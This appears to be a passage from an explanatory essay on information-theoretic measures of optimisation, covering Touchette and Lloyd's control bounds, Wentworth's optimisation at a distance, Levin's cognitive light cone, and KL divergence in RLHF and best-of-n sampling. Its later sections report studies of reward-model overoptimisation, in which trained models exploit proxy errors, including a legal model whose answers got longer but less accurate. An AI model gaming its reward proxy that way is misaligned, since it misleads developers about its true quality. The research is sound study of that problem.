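The information observed is the *mutual information* between the system's initial state and the controller's action, which is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the theorem, calls controllers "blind" if they have none of this information and "sighted" if they have some. Earplugs are blind because they block sound without detecting it, while noise-cancelling headphones are sighted because they detect the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave to cancel it.

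Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a single binary digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which a controller can either leave alone or flip. A blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because the digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a flip. A controller that observes the digit can flip it only when it is 1, so the result is always 0, and one bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty.

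Touchette and Lloyd (2004) explain the idea behind the proof in detail in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. We can group the initial states by the action the controller takes. Within each group the controller always does the same thing, so it is effectively blind and can't remove more entropy than the best blind controller. Its only advantage over a blind controller is that the groups have less entropy on average than all the states together, by exactly the mutual information. Combining the groups' outcomes can't lower the entropy further.

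The theorem also applies to Bostock's ordinary thermostat, which removes all 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the room in the example that starts with three matched pairs. A thermostat stuck on high could remove at most 1 bit, by turning an even mixture of hot and warm rooms into hot rooms. The theorem therefore proves that the working thermostat has at least 0.58 bits of information about the room. It has 1.58 bits, because each setting goes with exactly one temperature.

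*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the value of partial information with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player who can see some of the digits guesses the string. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible, and copies the digits they can see and guesses 1 for the rest.

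| Digits seen | Entropy of the output (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Theorem's limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The fifth digit alone removes 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total removed, not the gain from each further digit. The player often removes much less than the limit allows, so an estimate based on the limit can greatly understate what a controller knows. For example, a player who sees four digits removes 2.17 bits, from which an investigator could infer only that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information.

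A different starting distribution can improve the estimate. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always guesses correctly and removes all four bits of uncertainty, which proves that the player has at least three bits of information.

A player can have information about the perturbation without removing any of it. For example, a player who sees the whole string and always enters its exact opposite has five bits of information but removes nothing, because they never guess right.

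### Choosing the blind comparison

The blind term in the theorem is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove from any starting distribution, not just the one in the experiment. A harsher version of the game, in which a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000, shows why. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability, which gives one bit of uncertainty. A player who knows which string it is removes that bit, while the best blind player is wrong half the time and adds about 2.5 bits. If we used this blind result in the theorem, the limit for the sighted player would be −2.5 + 1 = −1.5 bits, but the sighted player removes 1 bit. If the string is certain at the start, a blind player can keep the entropy at zero, which gives the correct limit of 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

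Taking the best case over every start can make the theorem uninformative. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone's task is to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. A person who succeeds 99% of the time must have some information about the weather. The theorem can't be used to prove this, because someone who stays at home every day fails every time, which makes the outcome perfectly predictable. Entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, not whether it is good. A researcher on a Dovetail fellowship addressed this in 2026 by replacing entropy with the KL divergence between the outcomes and a goal distribution. The resulting limit resembles Touchette and Lloyd's but has a correction term.

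*Do-Divergence* compares a controller with a blind version of itself, so it doesn't need to search for the best blind controller. The blind version takes each action as often as the original does but ignores its observations, much as in Bostock's first measure. The KL divergence of the actual outcomes from the blind outcomes can't exceed the mutual information between actions and observations. The proof extends the comparison from outcomes to the full record of observations, actions and outcomes, which can't lower the divergence. In the full record, the two versions differ only in how actions depend on observations, so the divergence equals the mutual information.

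This divergence is 1.58 bits for both of Bostock's three-setting thermostats, exactly the information that the thermostat's setting initially carries about the room. His entropy score for the smarter thermostat is higher, at 2.2 bits, so the score doesn't measure the number of bits observed.

### Observing again and again

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the theorem for a single feedback action. A thermostat that acts 1,000 times can make 1,000 observations, and if it were controlling a chaotic system, it would need to keep observing. Touchette and Lloyd studied a simple chaotic equation in which errors grow on average by a factor of 2^λ at each step, where λ is now the growth rate in bits. If every available action lets errors grow at least this fast, the controller must gather at least λ bits per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. If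 errors double at each step, λ is 1, and to keep the state within an interval 0.01 wide, the controller has to measure it to within 0.005 every time.

### When a little information unlocks a lot

In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?*, Wentworth conjectured a similar one-for-one limit for a different quantity, then found a counterexample. He gives the system a random goal and asks how much an observer could learn about that goal from the outcome. This measures how many different outcomes the system can deliberately bring about, rather than how much uncertainty it removes.

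In the counterexample, a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. Without the password, the system has a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so it can send only about a billionth of a bit on average. With the password, it can send all million bits, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of control.

This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd. A system without the password nearly always gets the same output, zero, so there is almost no uncertainty left for the password to remove. The password instead lets the system choose between outcomes. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* replies that even a single bit of observation can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimization, but only if the world already contains something that works like a lock. Bank accounts and computer networks work that way, so a system that has observed very little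 may still be able to do a lot.

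## Measuring how far the effects reach

A system's *reach* is how far away, in causal steps, time or space, an observer can still detect its influence on outcomes. For example, a thief who knows the 50-bit password to a bank account can empty the account from another continent. None of the measures discussed so far includes this distance.

*Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that the interesting kind of optimisation steers things that are far away from the optimising system. The post models the world as a *causal graph*, a diagram in which each point is a variable and each arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects. A cut through the graph separates the system from its environment. Arrows leaving the system are its actions, and arrows entering it are its observations.

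Two parts of the graph are far apart if many layers of variables lie between them. Wentworth gives the example of planning a party, where the layers might be snapshots of the world at each moment between sending the invitations and holding the party. Similarly, when a system is trained through rewards, many layers lie between its actions and the reward they earn if the reward arrives much later.

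### The rock that optimises its own actions

Wentworth counts only optimisation of things far away from the system, which excludes objects like rocks. Without this restriction, someone could draw the cut around a rock, call everything it does to its surroundings an action, and claim that the rock optimises its actions because it always does exactly what it "wants". A commenter expressed the same intuition by noting that a messy room is sometimes cleaner after you add a person, and a bowl of sweets soon empties if you put a child in front of it, but a rock in the corner leaves the room much as it was.

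Distance in time complicates this answer. A rock's shape today largely determines its shape a century from now, which is many layers away. Another commenter recalled a lecture in which the mathematician John von Neumann described atoms as great evolutionary successes because they last so long, but could not find the source. Wentworth accepts that a rock arguably optimises itself, but replies that it optimises nothing outside itself. An investigator therefore has to look for effects that are both outside the system and far from it.

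A third commenter imagined a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock. The rock then affects distant things, although the person seems to be the optimiser. Wentworth replied that the post gives only some necessary conditions and doesn't settle where the boundary belongs. The post also leaves out whether the optimisation survives changes in the environment, which the corrected range measures.

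### What survives the journey

Countless arrows cross a cut around a human body, since air molecules constantly bump into hair and skin, but few people would call these collisions actions. It is also unclear where to draw the cut, since drivers, for example, often identify with the whole car. Wentworth handles both problems with a result from an earlier post, *The Telephone Theorem*.

The argument uses the mutual information between the current message and the original one:

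1. Mutual information can't increase from one player to the next, because each player hears only the previous player.
2. It can't fall below zero.
3. A quantity that never rises and can't fall below zero must approach some limit.
4. Close to that limit, each further step loses almost nothing.

In a long enough line, then, the players either pass a piece of information on almost perfectly or lose it completely. For example, they may preserve the message's length but lose its words. Information survives perfectly only if it is carried by a feature of each message that always equals the corresponding feature of the next. Wentworth calls this equality a *deterministic constraint*.

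In a closed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the details of where each molecule was. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, so only they remain useful for predicting the gas's behaviour far into the future.

The theorem has a loophole, because it requires the link to become exact only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Each cut adds an independent error of about 1 millimetre. With only one new piece each time, the typical error would reach 10 millimetres after 100 rounds and keep growing. When the number of pieces doubles each time, the errors partly cancel, and the average length stays within about 1 millimetre of the original however many rounds follow. Many copies of a message can therefore together preserve information that no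 single copy would.

*Optimization at a Distance* uses this result to redefine a system's actions as the information that leaves it and reaches distant parts of the world, and its observations as the information that reaches it from those parts. Most collisions with air molecules then affect distant things only through a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. It also matters less whether we draw the system's boundary around the driver or the car, because much the same information about the route reaches the destination either way.

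Physical size is only a rough guide to what survives. A commenter mentioned viruses, which are tiny but can have large consequences, and Wentworth agreed.

Another reader criticised the mathematics of *The Telephone Theorem* as close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that a chain can't keep losing information forever. The reader also had no idea how to find the surviving quantities in a system less familiar than a gas. This is a serious gap, because the redefinition is useful for measurement only if someone can identify those quantities. Wentworth's later post *The Lightcone Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) may offer a better foundation for the wider theory.

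### The dynamic-programming objection

Optimisation at a distance may not be a distinct kind of optimisation at all. *Dynamic programming* is a method for working backwards from a final goal to the value of each earlier step. When the researcher Adam Shimi first suggested to Wentworth that distance might matter, Wentworth objected that this method turns any utility function over distant outcomes into one over nearby actions:

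u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here X is the distant outcome, and the right-hand side is its expected utility if the agent takes action A. Suppose a successful party is worth 10 and a failed one 0. Sending the invitations today gives an 80% chance of success, and waiting until tomorrow gives 50%. The new function assigns 8 to sending them today and 5 to waiting. An agent that cared only about these two numbers would make the same choice as one that cared about the party.

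Wentworth later answered this objection by pointing out that every system that optimises something far away also optimises something nearby, but the reverse need not hold. Almost any system, including the rock, trivially optimises something nearby.

Wentworth acknowledges in a parenthesis that the post doesn't prove that optimisation at a distance is any less trivial, and leaves it to a later post to show that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't. Shimi recalls an intuition that there are more ways to optimise something nearby than to optimise one specific thing far away. This is plausible only if the target is chosen beforehand, as with the 30 coin flips.

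Shimi also doubted that rocks are the difficult case. It is much harder to tell a dangerous agent from something that behaves like a chimpanzee when little is known about either.

### Why the divergence can't grow

Wentworth then proved a theorem that quantifies optimisation at each layer as the KL divergence of the actual distribution from a baseline reference distribution. For a trained neural network, the reference might be the outputs of the same network with random weights. For a program that improves its answer in a loop, it might be the first answers the program tried. It could also be a uniform distribution.

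The system's direct outputs are layer 0, and the layers are numbered outwards from there. Let D(i) be the KL divergence between the two situations at layer i. The theorem assumes that only the system differs between them, so the environment turns layer i into layer i + 1 with the same probabilities in both.

The proof calculates the divergence for two neighbouring layers together in two ways. For any pair of variables, the divergence equals that of one variable plus the average divergence that remains in the other once the first is known:

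D(i and i+1) = D(i) + D(i+1 given i)

D(i and i+1) = D(i+1) + D(i given i+1)

In the first line, the last term is zero, because the environment treats a given state of layer i in the same way in both situations. In the second line, the last term can't be negative, because KL divergence never is. Setting the two lines equal gives

D(i) = D(i+1) + D(i given i+1) ≥ D(i+1)

The divergence therefore stays the same or shrinks with each layer. A commenter pointed out that this result is already in textbooks as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If the reference is uniform at every layer, a shrinking divergence means growing disorder.

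Suppose a system always sends a 1, whereas the reference is a fair coin. Each layer flips the signal with probability 0.1 before passing it on. The reference stays a fair coin, because flipping a random digit leaves it random. The system's signal fades as follows:

| Layer | Chance that the signal is 1 | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 75.6% | 0.20 |
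| 10 | 55.4% | 0.008 |

The proof accounts for the missing bits. Layers 0 and 1 together have a divergence of 1 bit. Layer 1 alone has 0.53 bits, and the other 0.47 bits are the divergence that remains at layer 0 once layer 1 is known.

The signal never quite reaches 50%, so the measured reach depends on the number of runs. To see a two-standard-error difference from a fair coin, an experimenter needs about 15 runs at layer 3, about 350 at layer 10 and about 30,000 at layer 20. A claim about how far a system's effects reach should therefore include the number of runs.

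The number of layers isn't a unit of distance either, because an investigator can pack the layers closely or loosely. Filan raised this problem in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from May 2022, and Wentworth agreed. Adding a layer that copies the signal perfectly would raise the count without weakening the signal, so comparisons between different environments need metres or hours instead. The information that arrives far away can also depend on direction. Filan imagined a house with one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another, pointing elsewhere, that broadcasts the heart rates of everyone inside. The house has a long reach along both beams, but each carries different information.

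*Optimization at a Distance* compares far-reaching optimisation to a phased array, a group of small antennas whose waves add up to one strong beam. Coordinated actions can likewise reach further than isolated ones. Suppose each layer of the flipping example sends the signal along three separate channels and passes on the majority result. Each layer's error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and 0.24 bits of divergence remain at layer 10 instead of 0.008. The divergence still never exceeds the original 1 bit.

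### Later optimisers and feedback

A commenter doubted that the theorem could hold when the environment contains another optimiser, because an early step might make a later one more effective. In the commenter's example, there are 128 equally likely states, and a process in the environment squeezes the first 64 into 16 and the other 64 into a different 32. If a system first confines everything to the first 64 states, the later process always uses its stronger rule, the one that squeezes 64 states into 16.

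The calculation partly supports the commenter. Before the later process runs, the system has lowered the entropy by 1 bit, from 7 to 6. Afterwards, the entropy is 5.5 bits without the system and 4 bits with it, so the difference has grown to 1.5 bits. But the KL divergence is 1 bit both before and after. The theorem holds for KL divergence but would be false for the reduction in entropy. Wentworth answered a similar question by saying that the theorem measures what the optimiser contributes and leaves out whatever else in the environment is optimising.

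Feedback is a bigger problem. A commenter under *Optimization at a Distance* objected that the phased-array picture omits long chains in which the agent and the environment affect each other in turn. Wentworth replied that the picture extends easily to a combined transmitter and receiver, and that this is obviously the right model for agents.

In that case, the theorem can fail if layer 0 includes only the action. Touchette and Lloyd's sighted controller flips its binary digit half the time, as does a reference that flips at random, so the divergence between their actions is zero. But the controller's result is always 0, while the reference's is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a divergence of 1 bit. The divergence increases because the controller's actions depend on the digit, which violates the theorem's assumption. If layer 0 includes both the digit and the action, the divergence there is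 also 1 bit, and the theorem holds.

The same care applies to a system that acts repeatedly. If a second transmitter at layer 5 resets the fading signal to 1, the divergence returns to 1 bit. An investigator who overlooks that transmitter would overestimate the first one's reach.

### An hour of game inputs

A reader applied the theorem to an online game that accepts about 10,000 binary inputs per second, each recording whether a key is pressed. The player has an hour, or 36 million inputs, to make something absurd happen, such as every character falling over dead at once. If the reference is random key presses, each exact sequence has a probability of 1 in 2^36,000,000, so a player can add at most 36 million bits. Perfect play therefore can't guarantee an event unless random key presses would already cause it with at least that probability. Wentworth confirmed this reading.

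Another commenter, tgbrooks, objected in *All of tgbrooks's Comments + Replies* that a game receives no input when the player walks away, so the natural reference is a string of zeros rather than random key presses. Any other sequence then has a reference probability of zero, so pressing a single key makes the divergence infinite. With random inputs the limit is finite, but tgbrooks considered it trivial because whatever sequence the player chooses already had some chance of occurring.

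The same change of reference affects the flipping example less drastically once the signal has left the system. If the reference always sends 0, the divergence is infinite at layer 0 but falls to 2.54 bits at layer 1, 0.84 at layer 3 and 0.033 at layer 10. It becomes finite because noise makes every signal possible under the reference, whereas a game that registers each key press perfectly has no such noise.

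A participant in the discussion suggested using an "instinctual" player as the reference, perhaps a statistical model that predicts each input from the previous few. This seems the best option for measuring skill. If such a model narrowed each second's inputs to about 1,000 equally likely patterns, choosing among them for an hour would provide about 36,000 bits instead of 36 million. The investigator would still have to justify the model, and tgbrooks was right that the theorem doesn't help with that choice.

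### A few lines of code

A commenter proposed a test case in which someone sends a few lines of code to a remote server. The code starts a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which then optimises every aspect of the world. The sender's contribution is small in bits, because the chance of producing those few lines by accident isn't astronomically low.

Wentworth agreed, but added that the sender can't choose what the superintelligence aims at without supplying more bits. Suppose the same code had a 1% chance of running anyway. Making sure it runs scores −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits, and no later layer can score more, even if the superintelligence rearranges the whole planet. Now suppose the code also contains 20 binary digits that set the goal, and these are random under the reference distribution. Choosing one of the roughly one million possible goals adds 20 bits, for a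 total of 26.6.

The theorem thus limits how precisely a system can select a distant outcome, compared with what the reference would have produced, but it doesn't limit the size of the effect. If the signal in the flipping example controls a million lamps that are all on when it is 1 and all off when it is 0, the divergence is still at most 1 bit, because the lamps always match. The divergence would also be the same if the signal controlled a bomb. To measure size, an investigator needs to calculate the gain in expected utility or count what has changed at the same distance.

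A large divergence far away also does not show that anything is being steered towards a goal. A reader of *Optimization at a Distance* imagined a laser beam that carries the text of the Bible into space and never hits anything. The beam preserves a lot of information over an enormous distance, and the reader leaned towards calling this optimisation. But under Flint's definition the beam is more like the satellite, since nothing returns it to its path after a disturbance.

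### Agents with nearby goals

A commenter asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to itself, and suggested that it would nearly always have to influence distant things to protect the nearby ones. Wentworth replied that he probably doesn't care about an agent that doesn't care about distant things even as a means to an end. In the AXRP interview he said much the same about a system that optimises only a one-centimetre cube around itself.

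This is a statement about which systems are worth studying, so such a system could still be optimising. The commenter's suggestion also matters in practice. An investigator who looked only at the coin, for example, would greatly underestimate the reach of the AI that guards against heads.

Bacteria seem to be another exception, because they follow chemical gradients towards food by responding to chemicals right next to them. Wentworth replied that most agents that persist over time are optimising their own future state, which is far in time from the present decision. AXRP describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by tracking its concentration as it swims. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium keeps going, and if it is falling, the bacterium stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. After someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of these bacteria, they all converge on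 it, even though the cube may be thousands of these local decisions away.

The reply works for bacteria, but it makes the distance condition easy to meet, since anything that lasts, including a rock, has a future self. The bacterium differs from the rock because bacteria released in different places end up at the same cube. That is evidence about the basin and the target set, and has little to do with distance.

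David Johnston, another commenter, preferred to ask whether a system affects parts of the environment that are large relative to its own size. Counting layers ignores size, so it gives the same reach to a hydroelectric dam and a pocket transmitter that both influence a town ten kilometres away. Johnston thought size mattered mainly for how likely such an agent is to arise. Someone comparing existing machines can leave size out or report it in a separate column.

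### Levin's cognitive light cone

A related measure from biology concerns a system's goals instead of its effects. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the developmental biologist Michael Levin defines a system's cognitive boundary as the most distant set of events, in time and space, that it can measure and tries to regulate. He calls this boundary a *cognitive light cone*, after the relativity diagrams that show which events a signal travelling at the speed of light could connect.

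Levin's diagram of a system's reach has two axes. The vertical axis is time, with memory extending down into the past and anticipation extending up into the future. The horizontal axis represents all three dimensions of space. A tick senses and acts on only what is immediately next to it, with little memory or foresight. A dog remembers much more, but no one can get it to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans can remember up to about 100 years back, plan decades ahead, and sometimes try to change events across the whole planet.

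The boundary can also shrink. Healthy cells work together to maintain a body for up to about a century. According to Levin, a cancer cell that has lost electrical contact with its neighbours treats the rest of the body as its environment and multiplies in ways that may kill both the body and itself within a year. Its boundary shrinks from the whole body to one cell in space, and from decades to months in time.

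Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe the light cone as the size of the goals a system can pursue. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a human can buy sugar for a cake or work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. They warn that the two axes, space and time, are only an approximation. Other dimensions include the complexity of a goal and the number of different means a system has of achieving it. A system can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. A honey bee, for example, can navigate a relatively large area but has limited depth in time.

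A system's goals and effects can extend over very different distances. A tick has a tiny light cone, but if it infects a traveller, the illness may affect people on another continent. Levin mentions people who are troubled by the eventual fate of the Sun. Their concern extends billions of years into the future, though nothing they do detectably affects the Sun. KL divergence at a distance would register the tick's effect but not the concern about the Sun, while the light cone does the opposite.

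The light cone is also much less exact. Levin calls it semi-quantitative and says it needs much more work before ethologists or AI researchers can readily apply it. It has no formula for combining space and time into one size. Drawing it also requires knowing the system's goals, which Levin acknowledges is difficult for unfamiliar systems. An experimenter can measure how far a machine's effects extend without knowing its goals, if they have a suitable reference to compare it with.

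## What measurements on trained AI models have found

For a language model, a convenient reference is the same model before developers trained it to give answers that people prefer. Developers usually start this training with a model that can already answer questions. People are too slow to judge every answer, so developers first train a second model, the *reward model*, on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

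The reward model's score is a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. The KL divergence of the trained model's answers from the starting model's answers is used to measure how strongly training has optimised for this score. Developers often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the model's answers close to the kinds that the reward model scores reliably.

### Picking the best of n samples

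The simplest way to optimise a language model's answers doesn't change the model at all. The starting model writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The usual formula for the divergence, in nats, is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the probability that a random answer scores lower than the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n × u^(n−1), because any of the n answers could be the best and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats.

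The derivation assumes that the model never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The best of n is then the better answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the divergence cannot exceed ln 2.

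| n | Usual formula (nats) | True value with two equally likely answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 16 samples and a δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula works well for long answers that can take many forms, but badly for short factual ones. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on questions such as the capital of France, the formula was clearly too high at about 20 samples. Studies that relied on it overstated how far best-of-n had moved from the starting model, and so understated how much quality it gained per nat.

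### How true quality rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed.

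The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The starting model scores zero. The constant α describes the early gains and β the later losses. Under the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since the divergence is d², best-of-n has lost all its gains when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Under the second formula, this happens at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

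Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, a divergence of about 6 nats. The formula still fitted when they tested it with 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimising against them lost less of the true reward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model had surprisingly little effect on where the true reward peaked, which was at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

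Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length when extra words no longer help. Random errors in the proxy do not explain the fall, because if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the proxy raises the gold score more slowly but never lowers it.

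The experiment also showed that KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. A change in wording that affects neither score still adds to the divergence, and a well-aimed change that adds little divergence can alter behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score.

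These results depend on using the gold model as the target, so they leave out any difference between its labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that can.

### Repeating the experiment

Some training methods learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The target was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a human-written one, so this result also depends on an AI judge.

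In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao's set-up with newer models and asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

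Their theory explains why Gao's curves begin like a square root. If the true rewards of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most

σ√(2K)

For the best of 16, K is 1.84 and the limit is 1.92σ. Choosing by the true reward itself would gain 1.77σ, so best-of-n comes close to the limit. But the gain from using a proxy is also limited by how much the proxy has learned. This second limit replaces K with ln(1 + 2pM), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimising beyond roughly ln(pM) nats therefore risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that threshold by only about 6 nats.

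In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. The data show that returns diminish very quickly, but for the smallest proxy they aren't enough to determine which logarithmic curve is right. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed collection instead of training a language model against the proxies, and they used no human labels.

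*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an exact expression for the best possible gain, which is the weight of the KL penalty times the sum of the two KL divergences between the old and new models, one in each direction. It claims to disprove the square-root rule, but the two results are compatible. If rewards are normally distributed, each divergence equals K and the expression reduces to σ√(2K). For other distributions the curve has a different shape, so the rule does not hold in general.

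A much smaller divergence can apparently accompany a large loss. *Better Call Reward*, a study of a model trained on legal reasoning, recorded the following early in training:

| Training step | Approximate KL (nats) | Correct answers out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | 37 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | 28 |

In a larger test, *Better Call Reward* (2026) compared answers from before and after the full training. Of 320 answers, 141 went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. Meanwhile, the answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

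The loss is convincing, but the KL figures are harder to interpret. If 0.0073 nats were the divergence between whole answers, the chance of a correct sampled answer could have moved at most 6 percentage points from where it started, but the table shows a drop of 17 points between steps 15 and 45. With only 84 questions, chance could account for part of the difference. The logged figure may also be an average per token (a word or part of a word), which would make the divergence over a whole answer far larger. Comparing KL figures therefore requires knowing whether each is per token or per answer.

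### When a small divergence allows an extreme score

Even an accurately measured divergence may not limit the proxy score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for *heavy-tailed* rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the chance that the starting model's answer scores above t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. Only one answer in a billion then scores above 1,000, and such answers average 1,500. If a trained model gives them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15. The divergence is

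0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 = 0.15 nats

If the model instead targets scores above one million, it needs them only once in 100,000 answers to gain the same 15 points, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. Targeting higher scores less often can make the gain arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small at the same time. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, however, a divergence of 0.15 nats allows a gain of at most 0.55.

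If the extreme scores come from errors in the proxy, the trained model can earn a very high reward while its answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that true quality grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality is light-tailed with no upper limit.

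The outcome therefore depends on the baseline's tail, which the researchers examined in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and, for Starling, another 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points despite diverging from the baseline by 13.35 nats. They could not search every possible text, so rarer and more extreme scores may exist.

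Gao's gold scores fell even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. It scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Selecting the highest proxy scores then mostly yields mediocre answers with errors that raised their scores, and as the threshold rises, average quality returns to its level before selection.

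The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training would find one. Capping the reward rules out such models, but it can distort the goal. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead measures distance with *Rényi divergence*, which gives more weight to outcomes that have become many times more likely. It proves that, for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence prevents unlimited gains in the proxy score. In the example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence, ln Σ q²/p, is 11.5 nats when the model aims for scores above 1,000 and 18.4 nats when it aims above one million. KL divergence ranks the two strategies the other way round and is almost zero for the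 higher target.

### Predicting behaviour with and without a goal

KL divergence ignores goals, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a suspected goal and ask how much it helps to predict behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a causal model, and mark the decision and the outcome that the suspected goal concerns.
2. For every achievable level of success, find the most random behaviour that reaches it.
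3. Choose whichever of these predicts the actual behaviour best, scored by the average logarithm of the probability it assigns.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction assigns 80% to that move and scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A prediction that assigns 50% to each direction scores −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69 nats.

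The score doesn't change if someone rescales the utilities, and it is zero if the decision can't affect the outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the cheese explains the mouse's behaviour, not whether the mouse gets it. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a perfect run of ten such choices would score 6.9.

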